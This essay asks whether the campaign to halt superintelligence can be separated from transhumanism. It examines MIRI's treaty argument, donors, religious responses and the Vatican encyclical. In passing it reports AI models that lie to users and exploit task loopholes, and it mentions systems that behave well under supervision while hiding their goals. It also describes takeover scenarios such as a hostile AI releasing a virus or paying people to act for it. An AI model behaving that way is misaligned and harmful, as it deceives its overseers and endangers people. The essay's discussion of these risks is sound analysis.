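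The association explains AI alignment through the Mormon story of the Council in Heaven. Before the world existed, Lucifer proposed to save all of God's spirit children by taking away their freedom. God rejected this and chose a plan that left them free to fail. The association sees a resemblance to Lucifer's plan in approaches to AI that put control above everything else. It wants people to mentor AI systems until the systems deserve trust, which it considers more like education than engineering. Cannon likewise wants an AI's moral compass to develop beyond the control of its makers or any central power, and warns that if people treat AI as a slave, it will come to embody their cruelty.

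The story supports caution more than the association acknowledges. God was in no danger of being killed by his children, but people who free an AI too early may not survive to correct the mistake. Youngblood himself says that God first put his children in a world where they could prove themselves, then shared his power with those who turned out to be trustworthy. Safety researchers do something similar when they test a system in a closed environment before releasing it. They need these controls because, as with the dog, good behaviour under supervision doesn't reveal the system's goals.

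The Christian association's leaders have taken an interest in AI policy. Its vice-president, Jonathan Gunnell, wants Christianity to influence how governments and companies manage AI, according to the Christian Transhumanist Association's *The Leadership Team*. Redding has advised AI and Faith, a group that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI ethics, since November 2023, according to the group's page *Micah Redding*. The Affirmation he helped write commits members to work against death, which would give them reason both to prevent an AI catastrophe and to want the cures that a successful superintelligence might bring.

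## Can AI safety separate itself from transhumanism?

Redding and Youngblood have no reason to separate AI safety from transhumanism, because they believe in both. A Baptist who fears superintelligence but shares Russell Moore's opinion of Christian transhumanists is in a more awkward position, because some of the people who warn most urgently about AI also hope their descendants will be something other than human.

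How much this should trouble him depends on what he wants to separate from transhumanism. The argument for stopping superintelligence might rest on transhumanist premises. Even if it doesn't, the people who make it and the donors behind the institutions that campaign for it might be transhumanists. The final aim of stopping might also be a world in which people eventually replace themselves. AI safety has got much further in separating its argument from transhumanism than in separating its people, institutions or final aim.

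### The argument, premise by premise

MIRI's case for a halt is a good test, because Yudkowsky co-founded the institute and still hopes for a transhumanist future. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead other countries in stopping work on superintelligence, possibly for decades. The argument has five premises and a conclusion, to which MIRI adds a hope about what happens afterwards.

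| Step | Can someone who rejects transhumanism accept it? |
|---|---|
| **Premise 1:** Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may soon succeed | Yes, since it is a forecast about engineering |
| **Premise 2:** Nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals, or how to check the goals it has | Yes |
| **Premise 3:** A superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control for good | Yes |
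| **Premise 4:** Nobody should take a serious chance of that | Yes, and more easily than many transhumanists can |
| **Premise 5:** An enforced international halt would reduce the danger and be worth its cost | Yes, though some will object to the enforcement |
| **Conclusion:** Governments should halt the development of superintelligence | Yes |
| **Added hope:** Once people can build it safely, they should | Only with a further belief about what would be good for humanity |

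Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and its danger depends only on how it performs. A believer who thinks that only a soul can reason may hesitate to accept the forecast, but it doesn't conflict with that belief. A chess program wins without understanding what winning is, and a machine could outmanoeuvre a government in the same way.

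The evidence about goals comes from existing models. Engineers create a model's behaviour by running an automatic process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can identify a goal by inspecting the result. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get leading models to produce what the developers forbid, and that the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

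Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if machines came to outperform people at everything. A Christian can agree that the risk is unacceptable because about eight billion people would die, without counting Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ years of simulated experience or weighing the danger, as he does, against a thousand extra years of life.

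The objections to enforcement are political. The treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that it would also mean giving up some benefits of AI and would create openings for authoritarian governments. A libertarian might reject it for those reasons, regardless of their views on mind uploading.

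A fierce opponent of transhumanism provides further evidence that the argument can stand alone. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky and Soares as enemies of the human species. But its author, who helped to popularise the term TESCREAL, agrees with them that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, and wants a permanent ban.

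The five premises don't support a permanent ban by themselves. If researchers learned how to give a superintelligence reliable goals, the second premise would become false and this argument for the halt would no longer hold. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue would need another reason, such as the belief that people should not create their own successors. MIRI needs another reason too, because showing that a machine is safe doesn't show that people should build it.

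### Does it matter who thought of it?

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, and the atheist Fred Hoyle defended a universe without a beginning. In 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow left over from the hot early universe. By then scientists could judge whether Lemaître was right without considering his religion.

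Safety researchers can settle some of their claims with tests that don't depend on anyone's views about transhumanism. If they report that a model deceives its testers, a Baptist engineer can repeat the test, and the first tester's hopes for the distant future won't affect the result.

Nobody can run such a test on the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Estimates of that risk are judgements, and when people can't check a judgement, they reasonably ask about the person making it. Yudkowsky has a poor record on dates. Truthdig reports that in 1996 he expected the Singularity in 2021, and that he also predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. That is a reason to discount his dates, but readers don't have to take his word that nobody can read a model's goals.

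Yudkowsky's transhumanism also counts partly in his favour, because he once planned to build superintelligence and so did not want to conclude that it would kill everyone.

The same hope would be a reason for suspicion later. If the researchers who had asked for the halt announced in 2050 that they had solved alignment, they would be giving themselves permission to do what they had always wanted to do, and few outsiders could judge whether they were right. So while a religious critic has little reason to dismiss the warning just because transhumanists issued it, the critic has good reason to want someone else to decide when the danger has passed.

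The transhumanist origins of AI safety can also affect its vocabulary. Since Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential, a bishop who joins a campaign against "existential risk" may be agreeing to more than he intends. He could ask the campaigners to write "human extinction" instead.

### People and money

Many people who now campaign against superintelligence did not come from the Extropians' mailing list. Fortune (2026) reports that Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. Elmore has written that she is an effective altruist, but that her organisation isn't part of that movement and doesn't seek its approval.

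Some campaigners are openly hostile to transhumanism. Joe Allen wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against it, and discussed the conservative case for regulating AI with the journalist Robert Wright on the NonZero Newsletter podcast in August 2025.

AI safety's funding is harder to separate from transhumanism. Pause AI took its name from a 2023 open letter by the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy organisation that is now Pause AI's largest single funder. Musk, who wants to merge people with machines, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, has also been a major donor to MIRI, which Truthdig describes as funded by the transhumanist investor Peter Thiel.

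Donors like these could steer an organisation away from criticising their own hopes, but they don't seem to have done so at the Future of Life Institute. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and links to Altman's essay *The Merge*. The same criticism would presumably apply to Musk's own plan.

MIRI has tried to separate itself from any fixed creed. In a 2024 statement, it said that its staff share only "a loose set of intuitions" and that it should drop any existing belief that turns out to be wrong. In principle, someone who rejects transhumanism could therefore work there. But in a footnote to another report from the same year, quoted by Truthdig, MIRI said that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic". An employee who thought humanity should never build them would disagree with the institute about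 the final aim.

### What is the pause for?

Yudkowsky has described the final aim more vividly than MIRI has. Truthdig quotes him looking forward to "a glorious transhumanist future". He has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones. He has said he would accept the sacrifice of all humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about one another and enjoyed life, though he added that people don't face that choice.

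Truthdig concludes that our species would die out even if Yudkowsky got the controllable superintelligence he wants. The quotations don't go that far, since he also saw a case for letting living people stay young without altering their minds. But his doubt about human children should worry anyone who thinks the human form is worth preserving. If everyone came to share that doubt, the species would end within a few generations without any killing.

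The title of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests the opposite aim. Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, urges governments to "close the Gates" to AI that combines a high degree of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that such AI would be a second intelligent species and would eventually replace us. He compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow what was happening.

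Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which is powerful but lacks at least one of the three properties. A system that predicts protein shapes well, for instance, can help doctors without being able to run a country. He admits that relying on tools would delay immortality and the cure of all diseases, and calls this "a real cost". A theologian who thinks endless earthly life would be a curse would be unlikely to see the delay to immortality as a loss.

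Aguirre allows that people may one day build more powerful systems, or even decide that machines would run the world better, provided they first understand the science and hold a worldwide discussion. He and MIRI therefore disagree less about the distant future than his title suggests. MIRI hopes people will build superintelligence, while Aguirre leaves the choice to them. The Truthdig article, which values our species as an end in itself, opposes ever building it.

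MIRI proposes stricter limits on present AI development than Aguirre does. In one example, Aguirre caps the number of arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model at 10²⁷. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of that number, and require approval for anything above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit training another like it, while Aguirre's cap would allow a run 250 times as large. MIRI's team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same amount of computation.

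Both proposals depend on tracking AI chips, which only a few companies can make, and on an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that governments start by building an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical means they would need to stop AI development. Countries could agree to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. MIRI expects the idea to appeal both to people who fear extinction and to those more worried about terrorism or political instability.

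The allies could fall out long before a halt ended. Aguirre cites the limits humanity has already set in fields such as human bioengineering and eugenics as a precedent for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use genetic or other enhancement during the halt to produce better alignment researchers. A government that accepted both the treaty and Aguirre's precedent might stop the AI companies and then forbid the enhancement programme that MIRI hopes would solve the alignment problem.

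### Fifty thousand signatures

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement of this common ground. Its signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and keep control. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. AI Safety Newsletter later reported more than 50,000 signatories.

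The phrase "not lifted before" allows people with incompatible final aims to sign in good faith, whether they want superintelligence in 2060 or never. The sentence sets two conditions for lifting the ban, but signatories don't promise to lift it once those conditions are met.

The signatories' comments differ on whether superintelligence should be built at all. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building it immoral and completely unnecessary. Another evangelical, Walter Kim, objects to a race without clear moral limits, which leaves room for building it more carefully. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the pope on AI, also signed.

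If scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe, the signatories would probably disagree about whether the public should support lifting the ban. Johnnie Moore could campaign against lifting it while Yudkowsky campaigned for it. They have postponed that argument, which is sensible if superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone first. But "strong public buy-in" is vague, and it doesn't settle whether a bare majority in rich countries could decide for everyone else.

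### The Vatican hears from a safety researcher

In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV asks who chooses the values when companies "align" AI with human values. MIRI's case for a halt depends on an earlier problem, whether anyone can reliably give a superintelligence any values at all. That case would be just as strong if everyone agreed about morality.

Leo's question becomes urgent once the technical problem is solved, and it is already urgent for weaker systems that developers can influence. An AI that faithfully served someone with Yudkowsky's hopes might help to bring about a world without ordinary human children. A Catholic would consider that a disaster even though the alignment had worked. Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, shares Leo's worry about who chooses.

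Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models, was an invited speaker at the encyclical's launch in May 2026. Fortune (2026) remarked on the oddity of a self-declared atheist and billionaire speaking beside the pope. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics whom those pressures couldn't sway.

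Olah came close to Leo's question when he said that computer scientists shouldn't decide alone what character to give an AI. He asked the Church to consider how poor countries could share in the gains from AI, what would help people and families flourish, and what AI models are. He raised the last question because his team finds internal states that function like joy, fear or grief and doesn't know what they mean. He didn't mention human extinction or transhumanism. He spoke for a company building advanced AI, so supporters of a halt would not accept him as their representative.

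Cardinal Fernández had attacked transhumanism from the same platform shortly before. *Pope Leo XIV unveils first encyclical with call to ‘disarm’ AI* (Colsy, 2026) reports that he described a "false mysticism" behind it, in which people put their faith in technology and their hope in the next product. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who had worked with Vatican departments, then warned that AI would not save anyone. In Colsy's report, none of the speakers connects transhumanism with the history of AI safety. Colsy himself mentions that Olah once received a scholarship from Thiel, whom he calls a vocal transhumanist. The scholarship shows how small these circles were, but it doesn't show that Olah shared Thiel's philosophy, since young people accept scholarships from donors they disagree with.

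British evangelicals had their own debate that autumn, after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *AI takeover*, published in Evangelicals Now in September, collected several responses. John Wyatt called talk of extinction "overblown" but thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, cited the Tower of Babel and urged caution.

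The biophysicist David Watts called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth "based upon a materialist worldview". People who campaign for a halt also believe it can be avoided. Watts added that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity. But a hostile AI might instead release an engineered virus, or pay people to do its work until it could manage without them.

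Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was suspicious of AI companies' calls for caution because they began just as the companies' share prices looked shaky. His suspicion is also about the source of a warning, and he gave the best answer to it himself when he noted that people outside the companies had been giving the same warning for years.

None of these evangelicals raised the transhumanist history of AI safety, and no religious critic appears to have accused the movement of having transhumanist origins as directly as Truthdig did. Tirosh-Samuelson comes closest, but she blames transhumanists for AI itself, not for the campaign to make it safe. The critics may not know the history, or they may think it matters less than what the companies are doing now.

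### Disown, defend or disclose

People in AI safety could publicly disown transhumanist aims. The Future of Life Institute came close with its Pro-Human declaration, which it announced with conservatives, progressives, trade unions and faith groups, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The position looks popular, since more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters supported human oversight of AI in the institute's *New Poll* (2026). But respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and people who support oversight may not care what Yudkowsky hopes for in the distant future.

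Only people who don't hold these aims can honestly disown them. If MIRI disowned them, its critics would say, with some justification, that it was hiding its beliefs more carefully than before. Other organisations could disown them honestly, but they might lose the help of the people who drafted the treaty.

They would also have to choose their words carefully, because "altering" humanity could include repairing a gene that causes a fatal disease. The declaration also rejects legal personhood for AI and says nobody should design an AI that deserves it, which would seem to rule out uploads. Youngblood would have trouble signing it, even though he fears misaligned AI as much as many of the signatories do.

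Transhumanists could instead defend their aims openly, arguing that governments should halt AI now because it might otherwise destroy a very good future. This would tell supporters what the halt was for. It would also tie the halt to much longer lives and brain chips, which most Americans told Pew they didn't want for themselves. If MIRI is right about how little time is left, it doesn't have time to win the public over to posthumanity first. Praising the future also gives listeners a reason to hurry toward it.

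The remaining option is to disclose the aims and cooperate only on policies that everyone supports. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher, told a story from the debates on human rights after the Second World War. Someone was surprised that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, and they replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. People are already asking why members of a coalition against superintelligence oppose it, so the members would have to cooperate while being open about their different reasons.

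Catholic moral theology offers a way to set the limits, though no church document seems to have applied it to this question. It distinguishes formal cooperation, in which someone shares a wrongdoer's intention, from material cooperation, in which she contributes to the wrongdoing without sharing that intention. A Catholic who supported MIRI's treaty would help prevent a massacre, which is good in itself, and wouldn't share the hope of building a posthuman world afterwards. If she paid for MIRI's supporters to select embryos for intelligence, she would fund an act her Church condemns.

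Disclosure also has drawbacks. Every frank sentence gives opponents something to quote, including companies that would like to dismiss the halt as the project of a strange sect. Some religious allies would leave. MIRI has already accepted some of these drawbacks by publishing its view, so it is unfair to accuse it of keeping its aim secret. But Truthdig says that Yudkowsky and Soares left the aim out of their bestselling book, and few of the book's readers will have looked for it in a footnote to a strategy document.

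Disclosure also leaves the allies with an agreement that could collapse as soon as it succeeds. They could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on who may end the halt. The 2025 statement gives the public a say, while MIRI's draft treaty puts an Executive Council in charge, whose only initial members would be the United States and China.
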